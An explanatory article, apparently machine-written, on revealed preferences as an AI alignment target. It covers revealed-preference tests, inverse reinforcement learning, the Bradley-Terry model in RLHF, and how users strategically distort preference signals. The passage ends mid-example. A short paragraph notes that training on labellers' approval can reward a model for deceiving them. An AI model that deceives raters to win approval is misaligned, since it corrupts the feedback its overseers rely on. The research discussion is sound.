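# Revealed preferences as an alignment target, and how people can manipulate them

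## Revealed preferences as a target for AI

A revealed preference is a preference that an observer infers from what a person does, rather than from what they say. For example, a music app may infer that a listener likes a song because they played it to the end, and then recommend similar songs. A listener who knows this might skip a guilty pleasure because they expect that playing it would bring too many songs like it. The app would then record a dislike for a song they enjoy. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) gives a very similar example, and some of the survey participants said they do this themselves.

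AI alignment is the field concerned with making AI systems act as people want, or as the systems should. Its researchers have to choose an alignment target, which is what an AI should act in accordance with, such as a person's instructions, intentions, preferences or values. Revealed preferences are one candidate. An AI with this target does what people's behaviour suggests they want, without needing to be told. But people who know that a system is learning from their behaviour can act differently to change what it does.

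### Six candidate targets

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, separates six targets that are easy to run together:

- Instructions: the AI does what the person tells it to do.
- Expressed intentions: the AI does what the person meant by telling it.
- Revealed preferences: the AI does what the person's behaviour suggests they prefer.
- Informed preferences: the AI does what the person would want if they were rational and well informed.
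- Interests: the AI does what is best for the person, objectively speaking.
- Values: the AI does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or the society defines it.

The order follows Gabriel's argument. Instructions fail when a system takes them literally, as with King Midas's wish that everything he touched turn to gold. A system that understands the intention behind the instructions avoids this problem, and Gabriel thinks researchers are right to work on building one. But powerful systems will probably run too fast for anyone to direct step by step, so they would have to make sound decisions by default, sometimes in unforeseen situations about which people have formed no intention.

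Behaviour looks attractive as a target because a system that reads it can respond to situations as they arise, without new orders. The system can also pick up the preferences of other people nearby and so avoid doing things that no one wants. The data are available, and welfare economists have studied the approach at length. The availability of data matters more than it may seem, because the targets further down the list can't be observed directly. To get at informed preferences, a designer has to correct the preferences people actually show, and Gabriel grants that a person's interests can't be observed directly either.

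These practical reasons show that a system could follow people's behaviour, but they leave open whether it should. Gabriel himself doubts that revealed preferences carry much authority, partly because people choose badly, and he recommends principles that combine several of the targets. He also writes mainly about one person using one AI, where a distorted signal mostly affects that person. Once a system pools many people's behaviour, the distortion affects others too.

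### From Samuelson to assistance games

Revealed preference is an idea from economics that predates AI. Economists once largely agreed that people act to get pleasure and that amounts of pleasure could in principle be compared. Vilfredo Pareto objected in 1909 that nobody could accurately measure pleasure, so economists should use only the order in which people rank things. Those rankings were still mental, but in 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, with no reference to the mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006), the proposal was very influential at the time, but economists mostly did not follow it, and Samuelson may have changed his mind later. They kept the method of observing what a person picks when other options are available and inferring a ranking from those choices.

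*Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2012) describes two sides in the dispute over Samuelson's proposal. Behaviourism holds that preferences only redescribe what people do. Mentalism, which the paper defends, holds that preferences are real things that economists cannot see, like electrons in physics. A strict behaviourist has trouble saying that the music app made a mistake about the skipped song, because the listener skipped it and therefore preferred skipping it, and there is no further fact to get wrong. To say that the app misjudged the listener, we need the notion of a true preference, meaning what a person prefers whether or not their behaviour shows it.

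Computer scientists came to the same kind of inference through reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which gives each outcome a number, and the system learns by trial and error to maximise the total. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell reversed the problem by starting with optimal behaviour and looking for the reward function behind it. Kang's *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (2026) treats machine learners' recovery of reward functions and econometricians' modelling of people's successive choices as two approaches to the same problem.

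*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two faults in the plan of having a robot learn a person's reward function and act on it. The first is that a robot that adopted the reward function of someone who wants coffee every morning would try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by making the robot's goal to get the person what they want. The second fault is harder to fix. The method assumes that the person acts alone and that every action is the best way of getting the job done, but a person who makes coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor teacher. A better teacher would explain the steps, show the robot where to find the spare coffee and let it try, and none of these actions fits the method's assumption.

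Their answer was the assistance game, which they called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, which depends on a quantity, θ, that describes what the human wants. At the start only the human knows θ, although both know how likely each possible value is. At each step they observe the state of the world, act, see what the other did, and collect the reward. Because they share the reward, the robot does better the more it learns about θ and the human does better by helping it learn, so nobody has to program teaching or learning as a separate goal.

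Researchers had previously solved such games only in very small worlds, typically with about ten possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) set one in Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks. A player builds a house, and an assistant helps without knowing which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans the player is following. A simulated player working alone finished about 71 per cent of the house using 200 building actions. With the assistant, the pair finished about 80 per cent and the player used 158. The assistant also saved real people work. These results are good evidence that the framework can grow beyond toy problems, but they provide little evidence about manipulation, because the player and assistant want the same house and the player has no reason to mislead.

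Learning from preference data has become the dominant technical approach to alignment. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) traces this approach to revealed preference theory and calls it "preferentist", a term from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024). People who take this approach assume that preferences adequately represent human values, that being rational means satisfying one's preferences as far as possible, and that fitting AI models to preference data is a sound way to make them safe. Strategic skipping is most relevant to the last assumption.

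### Which behaviour counts

A system can treat almost anything it observes a person do as a signal of their preferences. Shops record purchases, and platforms record clicks and dwell time (how long someone stays with a song, video or page). Robots can learn from demonstrations, in which a person performs the task or steers the robot through it. Systems can also learn from edits and corrections, and even a small one can reveal a lot. In the Minecraft game, the assistant had built the walls too high. When the player broke a single block, the assistant worked out the right height and removed the other extra blocks. Some buttons, such as a thumbs up, exist only to send a signal.

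People give up more to send some false signals than others. Someone who buys a book to mislead a bookshop has to pay for the book. Faking dwell time takes minutes, unless the person leaves the phone playing in another room. An author who makes an assistant's draft worse in order to train it is left with a worse draft. A thumbs up looks most like a plain statement of taste, but it is also the easiest signal to fake, because the sender gives up almost nothing. In Cen and colleagues' model, a listener who hears fifty seconds of a song may enjoy it just as much whether they then press "like" or "dislike", because the button affects only what comes later.

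The signal used to train many chatbots is harder to classify. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people called labellers judge a model's outputs, usually by comparing two of them, and developers train the model to produce outputs that such people would rate highly. Some researchers call these comparisons revealed preferences. *PARL* (2023), a paper on RLHF, does this and explains the term as the idea that people often do not know what they prefer until they see examples to compare, which differs considerably from Samuelson's meaning.

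A comparison lies somewhere between a choice and a statement. It resembles a choice because the labeller takes one output over another. But the labeller makes it because somebody asked, usually gives up nothing by choosing, and seldom has to live with the result. In those respects it is more like a survey answer. It also may not concern the labeller's own tastes, because developers typically want judgements by criteria such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Evidence about how honestly people shop therefore does not automatically apply to how honestly they label.

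### Strategic behaviour, teaching and manipulation

Behaviour is strategic when a person chooses it partly for its effect on what the system infers. Cen and colleagues make this precise by comparing two kinds of listener. A naive listener responds to each song in whatever way they enjoy most at that moment. A strategic listener responds in the way they expect to bring the most enjoyment over all the songs to come, based on how they believe the app turns behaviour into recommendations. This belief can affect their behaviour even if it is wrong. If there is only one song, the two listeners behave alike, since there are no later recommendations to affect.

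Suppose that hearing a guilty-pleasure song is worth 1 to a listener and skipping it is worth 0. The listener believes that playing it will add ten similar songs to the queue, each worth 0.3 less than whatever would have played instead. Playing the song then gains 1 now and loses 3 later, so a strategic listener skips it, while a naive listener plays it. If the app's designers assume that everyone is naive, they will wrongly conclude from a skip that the listener dislikes the song. The strategic listener skipped it because they sensibly preferred a varied queue to three minutes of pleasure.

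Teaching is strategic behaviour that brings the system's inference closer to the person's true preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a small example in which a human and a robot make office supplies. Each paperclip is worth θ to the human and each staple is worth 1 − θ. The human moves first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

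If θ is 0.49, the human cares very slightly more for staples. A human who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. If the robot assumes that people do whatever is worth most to them at the moment, it can infer from two staples only that θ is below 0.5. With all values equally likely beforehand, the robot's average estimate is 0.25, and it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to the human. Had the human made one of each, the robot would have estimated θ at 0.5 and made 50 of each, worth 50. The human would have lost 0.02 on the first move and gained 4.1 on the second. The human is better off making one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55.

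So the human made something other than what they liked best, and this improved the robot's estimate of their preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also found, in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly drawn sets of preferences, that demonstrations designed to teach did better than expert ones on every measure they used. They conclude that designers should expect experienced users to depart from straightforward behaviour in this way.

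Manipulation is strategic behaviour that gives the system a false picture of a person's preferences in order to change what it does. The human in the paperclip game has no incentive to manipulate the robot, because it serves that human alone and the two share a reward. The incentive is clearer when one person's behaviour also affects what others get. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) lists some possibilities: spam-like activity to make a favourite musician look more popular, glowing reviews to promote a product to other buyers, and deliberately inaccurate answers when a system asks about tastes.

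That paper expects most users to behave non-strategically. Survey evidence in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) suggests otherwise, at least for people's own feeds, which a majority of respondents had deliberately tried to shape. In addition, 32 respondents said they had tried to shape other people's feeds. Of 20 who explained why they had engaged with content for that purpose, 16 wanted to promote sources they liked or morally supported. Of 20 who had held back from engaging, 8 were trying to filter out material they thought harmful. All of this is self-reported. Much of the behavior is well meant, but a platform that treats such clicks as personal taste will still misjudge the user's preferences.

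Skipping the song is a borderline case between teaching and manipulation. Which one it is depends on whether the skip makes the app's estimate more or less accurate, and nobody can tell without knowing what the app is estimating. If it estimates how much the listener likes each song, the skip is misleading and counts as manipulation, though it is harmless. The skip may instead correct an error, and so count as teaching, if the app estimates what mix of songs the listener wants. Cen and colleagues lean towards this more charitable interpretation and describe such users as helping the algorithm learn their preferences.

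Behaviour can also be a poor guide to preferences when nobody is being strategic, because people make mistakes. Researchers often model a person as "noisily expert", someone who usually takes the better action but errs more often when the difference between actions is small. Tastes also change. A listener who drops jazz after ten years may just be tired of it, in which case the new behaviour is accurate and the old data are out of date. The original assistance game leaves this out, since θ stays fixed. A useful test for strategic behaviour is whether the person would act the same way if they were sure that no system would learn from it. The person who made a mistake would, and so would the former jazz fan, but the listener with the guilty pleasure would play the song. The test is hard to apply because a platform sees only the behaviour, and Cen and colleagues note that it has no easy way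 to separate a response to the content from an attempt to steer the algorithm.

The system can also influence the person. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that labellers can mistake unhelpful outputs for good ones, so training on their approval can reward a model for deceiving them. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) warns that personalised assistants leave users open to inappropriate influence. People influenced in this way may act sincerely, so their behaviour is not manipulation in the sense defined above, but it can mislead a system just as badly about what they would otherwise have wanted.

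## How preferences are inferred from behaviour

To infer a preference from behaviour, an analyst needs a rule that links the two. Economists check purchases against the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP). Researchers who study sequences of actions, such as driving a car or steering a robot, often use maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. Developers who train chatbots on comparisons commonly use the Bradley-Terry model. All three rest on the idea that people tend to choose what they prefer. They differ in how they treat mistakes, which determines whether an analyst can estimate how strongly a person prefers an option or only which option they prefer.

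### GARP and Afriat's theorem

A GARP test uses a list of a person's purchases, with the quantities bought and the prices at the time. If the person bought bundle A when bundle B cost no more, the analyst infers that they like A at least as much as B. If B was cheaper, the analyst infers that they like A more, because they could have bought B and had money left over for something extra. These inferences form chains, so someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, should like A at least as much as C. GARP requires that if a chain ranks A at least as high as C, the person never bought C when A was cheaper.

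Suppose apples cost 2 and pears cost 1, and a buyer spends 5 on two apples and one pear. The next week the prices swap, and the buyer spends 5 on one apple and two pears. Each week, the other week's bundle would have cost only 4, so the buyer seems to prefer each bundle to the other. Nobody with fixed tastes can do that, so the purchases violate the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP).

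A person who always buys the affordable bundle they like best will pass GARP. Sydney Afriat proved the reverse in 1967: if a set of purchases passes GARP, there is a utility function (a rule that gives each bundle a number, higher for bundles the person likes more) under which every purchase was the best the person could afford. The theorem needs a small assumption about tastes. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* that without one, every possible set of purchases fits some utility function, because a buyer who is indifferent between all bundles might buy anything. It is enough to assume that the buyer could always find a slightly better bundle close by, such as the same one with a bit more fruit.

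To do the computation, the analyst looks for two numbers for each purchase t: a utility level, uₜ, and a positive number, λₜ, which is roughly how much extra utility a little more money would have bought. For every pair of purchases s and t, these numbers must satisfy

uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ × (cost of bundle s at the prices of t − cost of bundle t at the prices of t).

In the fruit example, the bracket equals 4 − 5 = −1 in both directions. This gives u₂ ≤ u₁ − λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − λ₂. Adding the two inequalities gives 0 ≤ −(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both λs are positive. Computers can run this check quickly, even on long lists of purchases.

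When the purchases satisfy GARP, many utility functions fit them, and those functions can rank bundles very differently. Suppose the buyer had instead taken one apple and three pears when apples were expensive, and three apples and one pear when pears were expensive. Each purchase would again have cost 5, but the other bundle would have cost 7, so the buyer never turned down an affordable alternative. These purchases satisfy GARP, and they fit utility functions that rank the apple-heavy bundle higher, lower or equal to the other. Even when purchases determine a ranking, they don't determine the utility values, because any rescaling that keeps the order fits equally well. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, concludes that a single best estimate of the utility function is not useful here, and that analysts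 should keep the whole set of functions that fit and use it to make predictions.

A single inconsistent pair is enough to fail GARP, so economists also measure how serious the failure is. The usual measure is the critical cost efficiency index, which Afriat introduced in 1973. The analyst counts an alternative as affordable only if it cost no more than some fraction, e, of what the buyer spent, and finds the largest e at which the contradictions disappear. In the fruit example, the buyer spent 5 each week and the alternative cost 4. If e is above 0.8, the reduced budget is more than 4, so the alternative is still strictly cheaper and the contradiction remains. At e = 0.8, the reduced budget is exactly 4, so the alternative is no longer strictly cheaper in either week and the contradiction disappears. The index is therefore 0.8, while purchases that pass GARP score 1.

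The index may not mean that the buyer wasted a fifth of their money. Andrews (2026) notes in *Revealed Rationality* that the economist Federico Echenique has objected to common interpretations of the index, and that purchases that fail GARP can still score 1 when an alternative cost exactly as much as the buyer spent. Another approach is to calculate how much a trader could make from the buyer's inconsistency. A trader could buy each fruit bundle for 4 in the week it was cheap and sell it for 5 in the week the buyer wanted it, making 2 in total on sales of 10.

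A high score is evidence only that choices are consistent. Andrews cites a 2023 experiment in which GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model, averaged more than 0.997 on budget tasks in four areas, higher than human subjects in comparable experiments. He points out that a terrible utility function can still be consistent, so he does not take the result as a sign that the model had good preferences.

### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

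Inverse reinforcement learning infers preferences from behaviour in which each action changes the situation for the next one, as when a driver turns left and is then on a different road. Its most popular form is based on *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008).

*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes the standard method for inferring preferences from behaviour. The inputs are demonstrations of a person doing a task, a model of how actions change the world, and a list of features. Features are things a computer can count that the designer thinks might matter to the person, such as minutes of driving or tolls paid. The simplest version assumes that the person's reward is a weighted sum of these features, with unknown weights.

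Because the reward is a weighted sum of features, a system whose behaviour produces the same average total of every feature as the person's behaviour also earns the same average reward. This holds whatever the weights are, so the system can do as well as the person even if nobody has worked out what the person wants. Usually, many ways of behaving match the totals. The method picks the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most random one, to avoid building in any regularity that the data don't support. The "causal" version counts only the randomness in the person's choices, given what they could know at the time. Gleave and Toyer explain that counting the randomness of the outcomes too would favour actions with uncertain and possibly risky results.

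The most random behaviour that matches the totals turns out to have a simple form, in which better actions are exponentially more likely:

probability of action a in situation s = exp(Q(s,a)/λ) ÷ (the sum of exp(Q/λ) over all available actions).

Q(s,a) is the reward from taking the action now plus the expected value of everything that follows. λ (a different quantity from Afriat's λₜ) sets how noisy the person's choices are. As λ approaches zero, the person almost always picks the best action, and when λ is large, they choose almost at random. With λ = 1, an action worth 1 more than another is about 2.7 times as likely, and one worth 2 more is about 7.4 times as likely. Every action has some chance of being chosen, so a clumsy demonstration doesn't rule out any reward function, and the analyst treats the clumsiness as random error.

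To find the weights, the computer starts with a guess, predicts how a person with those weights would behave, and compares the predicted feature totals with the real person's. It raises the weight of any feature whose real total is higher than predicted and lowers the weight of any whose real total is lower. It repeats this until the totals match.

For example, suppose a commuter can use two quiet roads or one busy road, and the only feature is whether a road is quiet. The commuter takes a quiet road on 80 of 100 trips. With a starting weight of zero, the model predicts equal use of the three roads, or about 67 quiet trips, so the computer raises the weight until each quiet road is twice as likely as the busy one. The predicted trips are then 40, 40 and 20, and the weight on quietness is the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69. The output is this weight and a prediction of how the commuter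 will behave. It would be the same if the commuter had made all 80 quiet trips on one road, perhaps because it passes a bakery, since the designer didn't include bakeries in the features.

Later versions replace the weighted sums with neural networks, and have learned rewards from pixels and in simulated robot control. Researchers still use the principle of choosing the most random behaviour that fits. For example, *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) applies it to models of very large populations. Gleave and Toyer also describe a Bayesian alternative that gives a probability to every reward function compatible with the demonstrations. It makes the remaining uncertainty more explicit, but it is hard to scale up, and when they wrote, researchers had shown it working only in fairly simple environments.

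### The Bradley-Terry model

In RLHF, the data are comparisons: a labeller sees two outputs and picks one. The Bradley-Terry model gives each output a score, r, and sets the probability that a labeller picks A over B at

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

This is the exponential rule from the commuter example with only two actions, λ equal to 1 and no later consequences from the choice. The computer looks for the scores that make the labellers' actual choices most probable. Adding the same amount to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between scores matter.

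If labellers pick A with probability p, inverting the formula gives a gap of ln(p/(1 − p)), where ln is the natural logarithm. The gap is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1, when they pick A 73 per cent of the time, and ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9, when they pick it 95 per cent of the time.

| How often labellers pick A | Implied gap between A and B |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 73% | 1.0 |
| 88% | 2.0 |
| 95% | 2.9 |
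| 99% | 4.6 |

The estimated strength of a preference depends entirely on how consistently people choose. A labeller who would honestly pick the friendlier of two replies 73 times in 100, but who picks it 95 times to make a point, nearly triples the apparent value of friendliness. Each changed answer has more effect as the choices approach unanimity. Moving from 73 to 95 takes 22 changed answers and adds 1.9 to the estimated gap in value between the replies, while moving from 95 to 99 takes only four more and adds another 1.7. If labellers pick the friendlier reply every time, no finite gap is large enough to fit their choices, and the estimate keeps growing unless the developer limits it.

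Testing purchases against the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) yields only a ranking, so a buyer can't make a preference look stronger by repeating a purchase. But a developer who has to trade friendliness against accuracy needs to know how much each matters, which a ranking doesn't show.

Even when labellers answer honestly, the consistency of their choices doesn't show how strong their preferences are. A labeller may pick the friendlier reply 95 per cent of the time because they care a lot about friendliness, or because they care a little and read very carefully. In the exponential rule, choices depend on the gap divided by λ, so a gap of 1 with λ = 1 produces the same choices as a gap of 2 with λ = 2. The standard model gives everyone the same λ, so more careful labellers appear to have stronger preferences.

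### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

The problem of the indifferent fruit buyer also arises in inverse reinforcement learning. If every outcome has a reward of zero, every action is equally good, so a reward of zero everywhere fits whatever a person does. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell called the general problem degeneracy, meaning that many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. They suggested choosing the reward function under which the person's behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. Since scaling up all the rewards widens the margin, the method also needs a cap on their size, as lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain. The method gives one answer, but the person's behaviour doesn't show that it is the right one.

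Some of the ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every reward never changes which actions are best. Gleave and Toyer are more concerned about reward functions that agree in the situations where the person was observed but disagree in others. A car maker that learned from customers' driving in a warm country might find two reward functions that lead to the same driving on dry roads but very different driving on ice.

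Assuming that people make random errors gets rid of the zero reward, because under the exponential rule, someone with nothing to gain would choose at random, and most people don't. But this does not make the answer unique. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, suppose that the analyst knows exactly how likely the person is to take each action in each situation, and show that infinitely many reward functions still fit. The analyst can choose any value v(s) for being in each situation, and the following reward function will reproduce the behaviour perfectly:

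reward(s,a) = λ × ln(probability of a in s) + v(s) − γ × (expected v in the next situation).

Here γ is the discount factor, which sets how much the person cares about later rewards. This happens because there are more rewards to find than independent numbers in the behaviour. With 10 situations and 3 actions in each, there are 30 rewards to find. The action probabilities in each situation must add up to 1, so the behaviour supplies only 20 independent numbers, which leaves 10 of the rewards free to take any value. Cao and colleagues say the underlying difficulty is separating immediate rewards from future ones.

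The behaviour of the listener who skips a guilty-pleasure song is ambiguous in the same way. They expect playing it to gain them 1 now and lose them 3 later, so playing it is worth 2 less to them than skipping it. If they follow the exponential rule with λ = 1, they will play the song about 12 per cent of the time. An analyst who sees this could conclude that the listener enjoys the song 2 less than skipping it and expects no later effects, or that they enjoy it 1 more and expect to lose 3 later, because both explanations predict the same behaviour.

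### Preferences and irrationality

The methods above assume that the analyst knows how people turn preferences into actions, whether they do so perfectly or with random errors of a known size. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes the person's biases and mistakes. The analyst has to work out both from the behaviour alone.

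For any behaviour and any reward function at all, some planner connects them. Armstrong and Mindermann give three extreme explanations that fit everything a person does:

- The person has no preferences, and their planner produces this behaviour regardless of the reward.
- The person is perfectly rational, and what they want is to do exactly what they do in each situation.
- The person is perfectly irrational. They want to avoid doing what they do, and they fail every time.

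None of these three explanations is a sensible account of a human being, but a preference for simple explanations does not exclude them. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward function. All three do well by this measure, because a short program can build each of them from the behaviour itself, which any explanation has to reproduce anyway. A sensible explanation probably needs a longer program, because it would have to specify details such as how far irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

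They call this last claim a conjecture and support it with informal arguments. These arguments also assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible explanation is very short. The argument about opposites needs fewer assumptions. If we reverse the reward function in the true explanation, and also reverse the planner so that it aims for the lowest reward instead of the highest, the behaviour is the same and the program is barely longer. We therefore can't use a preference for simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

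More data would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the analyst can predict the person perfectly. Watching the person in more environments might not help either, because someone who is perfectly irrational in one environment could be perfectly irrational in all of them.

### What added assumptions can repair

Assuming that people are noisily rational means assuming that they choose better actions more often. This rules out the explanations that they have no preferences and choose at random, or that they always choose the worst option. It doesn't rule out the third extreme explanation, that people want to do exactly what they do. That explanation corresponds to setting v(s) to zero everywhere in Cao and colleagues' formula, so that the person likes each action for its own sake and doesn't care where it leads.

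Cao and colleagues prove that an analyst who observes behaviour driven by the same reward function under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, can recover that function up to a constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a condition for when two environments are different enough, based on how people's actions affect each one.

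Suppose that the listener with the guilty-pleasure song also uses an old music player that learns nothing. Playing the song there is worth 1 and has no later downside, so they play it 73 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent on the app. An analyst who knows both figures, and knows that only the app learns, can infer that the listener enjoys the song but expects playing it on the app to have a downside later.

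However, this solution only works if the listener's tastes are the same in both places and the analyst knows how noisy the listener's choices are, how much they discount the future and how each device responds. The listener's errors must also be random, and people's errors often aren't. Someone who means to get up at six but presses the snooze button every morning is repeating the same mistake, and an analyst who assumes random errors will grow more confident each morning that the person would rather stay in bed. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that repeated mistakes like this distort the inference. Researchers have had some success in estimating preferences together with particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, but they have to decide in advance which biases to look for.

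Asking people to compare options helps with situations that never came up in the demonstrations. The car maker could ask its customers how they want the car to handle ice. Gleave and Toyer note that answering these questions takes more mental effort. Comparisons also bring back the Bradley-Terry model's difficulty in telling strong feelings from careful answers.

Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of inferring preferences. People regularly judge each other's preferences and mistakes, and they often agree. They could not have learned to do this from behaviour alone, so they must share what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. A system could use such assumptions too, but its designers would have to supply them, and the quality of the inferred preferences would depend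 on the quality of the assumptions.

### Behaviour that depends on its use

The methods also assume that people's behaviour does not depend on how someone will use it, and manipulation directly violates this assumption. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas described a closely related problem. He argued that a statistical model of people's choices under one government policy can mislead officials about a different policy, because people will adapt their choices to the new one. Cao and colleagues cite his argument to explain why finding a reward function that reproduces people's current behaviour is often not enough. Letting a system act on people's behaviour is itself a new policy, and people can adapt to it.

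In a GARP test, the analyst makes the assumption when deciding what is in a bundle. The analyst assumes that the fruit buyer cares only about apples and pears. But the shop might send each customer a voucher for whichever fruit they bought most of. A voucher for the more expensive fruit is worth more, so a buyer who stocks up on it may be choosing sensibly, even though the index is only 0.8. The test can also err the other way. A person who consistently imitates someone else's tastes will pass GARP with a perfect score, which limits the test's use for detecting manipulation. Krishnamurthy applies revealed preference to an adversary's radar, which adapts its signals to what it observes, and asks how an engineer could design a radar that hides its utility function from such analysis.

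In maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the assumption enters through the features and the model of the world. Cao and colleagues point out that many methods tacitly treat the demonstrator as myopic, responding only to immediate rewards. This describes the naive listener but not the strategic one. Methods that look ahead cover only the consequences the designer has included. If the designer leaves out the app's own learning, these methods will also record a dislike for the skipped song. People can exploit this by changing their feature totals. A commuter who wants more quiet roads, and knows that city planners are counting trips, might take the busy road 4 times in 100 instead of 20, which raises the estimated weight on quietness from 0.69 to about 2.5. When several people's demonstrations feed the same estimate, each has a reason to exaggerate like this.

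The Bradley-Terry model assumes that the gap r_A − r_B, which determines how likely a labeller is to pick A, depends only on the two outputs. A labeller who is also thinking about how their choice will affect the trained model has a further reason to pick one of them. Suppose a labeller prefers A to B by 1, and the hope of influencing the model adds 1.9 in favour of A. They will pick A 95 per cent of the time, and the developer will conclude that A is better by 2.9.

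A designer can drop the assumption by treating the system's learning as part of the world the person acts in, as assistance games do. The designer then needs to know what each person believes about the system, because two listeners with identical tastes may behave differently if only one of them thinks the app learns from skips.

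## How revealed preferences differ from stated intentions

The simplest way to find out what people want, or what they believe about a system that learns from them, is to ask them. An answer is a stated intention if it tells an AI what to do and the AI takes it as the person meant it. People's words and behaviour often match, and then an AI could follow either, but the choice of target matters when they conflict.

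Suppose a user asks their phone's AI assistant on Sunday afternoon to help them stop scrolling through social media after eleven at night. At eleven on Monday, the assistant shows a reminder, but the user dismisses it and scrolls until half past twelve. The same thing happens on Tuesday and Wednesday. If the assistant targets stated intentions, it should keep showing reminders and perhaps try something firmer, such as closing the app. If it targets revealed preferences, it should treat the three nights as evidence that the user would rather scroll than sleep. It should then drop the reminders and, if it also picks the posts, look for more like the ones that kept the user awake.

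If the user had dismissed the reminders for only three nights, most people would probably still honour the request. After a year, it would be more reasonable to think that the user had changed their mind. Asking for help is also behaviour, so a designer who chooses revealed preferences as the target still has to decide how much weight to give the request relative to the scrolling.

### What each target tracks

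| | Stated intention | Revealed preference |
|---|---|---|
| What it tracks | What the person wants the AI to do, as they see it when they speak | What the person picks from the options in front of them |
| When it is available | When the person has formed an intention and expresses it | Whenever the person acts and a system records it |
| How it fails | The person is mistaken, leaves things out, means harm or says what sounds good | The person acts on impulse, out of habit, in ignorance or for lack of options, or the analyst misreads them |
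| What it costs to fake | Very little, but the AI can ask questions | Usually some money, time or enjoyment, but the behaviour comes with no explanation |

Statements can cover more situations than behaviour can. In *How are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) give the example of a diner. Someone could ask her how many courses she plans to eat when dinner is four hours away, or while she is trying on a wedding dress, but her behaviour shows only what she orders at the restaurant. Gabriel raises a similar problem about emergencies, which matter a great deal morally but seldom happen, so there is little behaviour to learn from. But people also make many choices they never talk about, such as how long to look at each photograph on their phone.

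Economists have traditionally dismissed what people say about their preferences because talking, unlike acting, usually has no consequences for the speaker. Beshears and colleagues agree that an analyst can't take such reports at face value. They add that people sometimes act to send a signal too, so the problem with reports is not a reason to trust only behaviour.

An AI can also ask follow-up questions about a statement. If the user falsely says they want to sleep, the assistant might ask whether weekends count, or what it should do when they ignore a reminder. A determined liar can make up answers, but has to keep them consistent. The assistant can't question ninety minutes of scrolling this way, so it can only compare that night with others.

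Behaviour is protected in a different way, because companies often record it without the person's knowledge. Someone who doesn't know that a platform measures how long they look at each post has no reason to look longer for show. This protection ends when they find out. People who don't know they are being recorded can also, in effect, give an AI an instruction without realising it, whereas the user who asked for help on Sunday knew they were making a request.

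### Choices that misrepresent the chooser

Beshears and colleagues distinguish revealed preferences from normative preferences, meaning a person's actual interests. They expect the two to differ most often when people passively accept a default, face a complicated decision, have little experience with it, are targeted by marketing, or weigh costs and benefits that arrive at different times.

Four companies changed how employees joined the retirement savings plan. When employees had to sign up, between 25 and 43 per cent were in the plan six months after starting work. When the company enrolled them automatically and let them opt out, between 86 and 96 per cent were in it. An AI that inferred preferences from enrolment would conclude from the first policy that most people don't want to save for retirement, and from the second that nearly everyone does. *Debiasing or regularisation?*, a paper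 on the idea of a true preference in economics, describes the general difficulty that people's choices vary systematically with features of the situation that have no plausible bearing on their welfare.

An employer can remove the default by requiring everyone to choose. Enrolment is then between the other two figures, slightly closer to the automatic one. Asking employees in this way gives better evidence of what they want.

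Differences in timing can explain the late-night scrolling. Beshears and colleagues describe a person who gives anything in the future half the weight it would have in the present. In their example, an investment costs 4 and brings a benefit of 6 one period later. Applied to the scroller, putting the phone down at eleven costs 4 in lost entertainment, and being rested the next day is worth 6. On Sunday afternoon, both lie in the future, so the user halves both:

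½ × 6 − ½ × 4 = 1.

Stopping looks worthwhile, and the user asks for help. At eleven on Monday, the entertainment is immediate and counts in full, but the rest is still in the future:

½ × 6 − 4 = −1.

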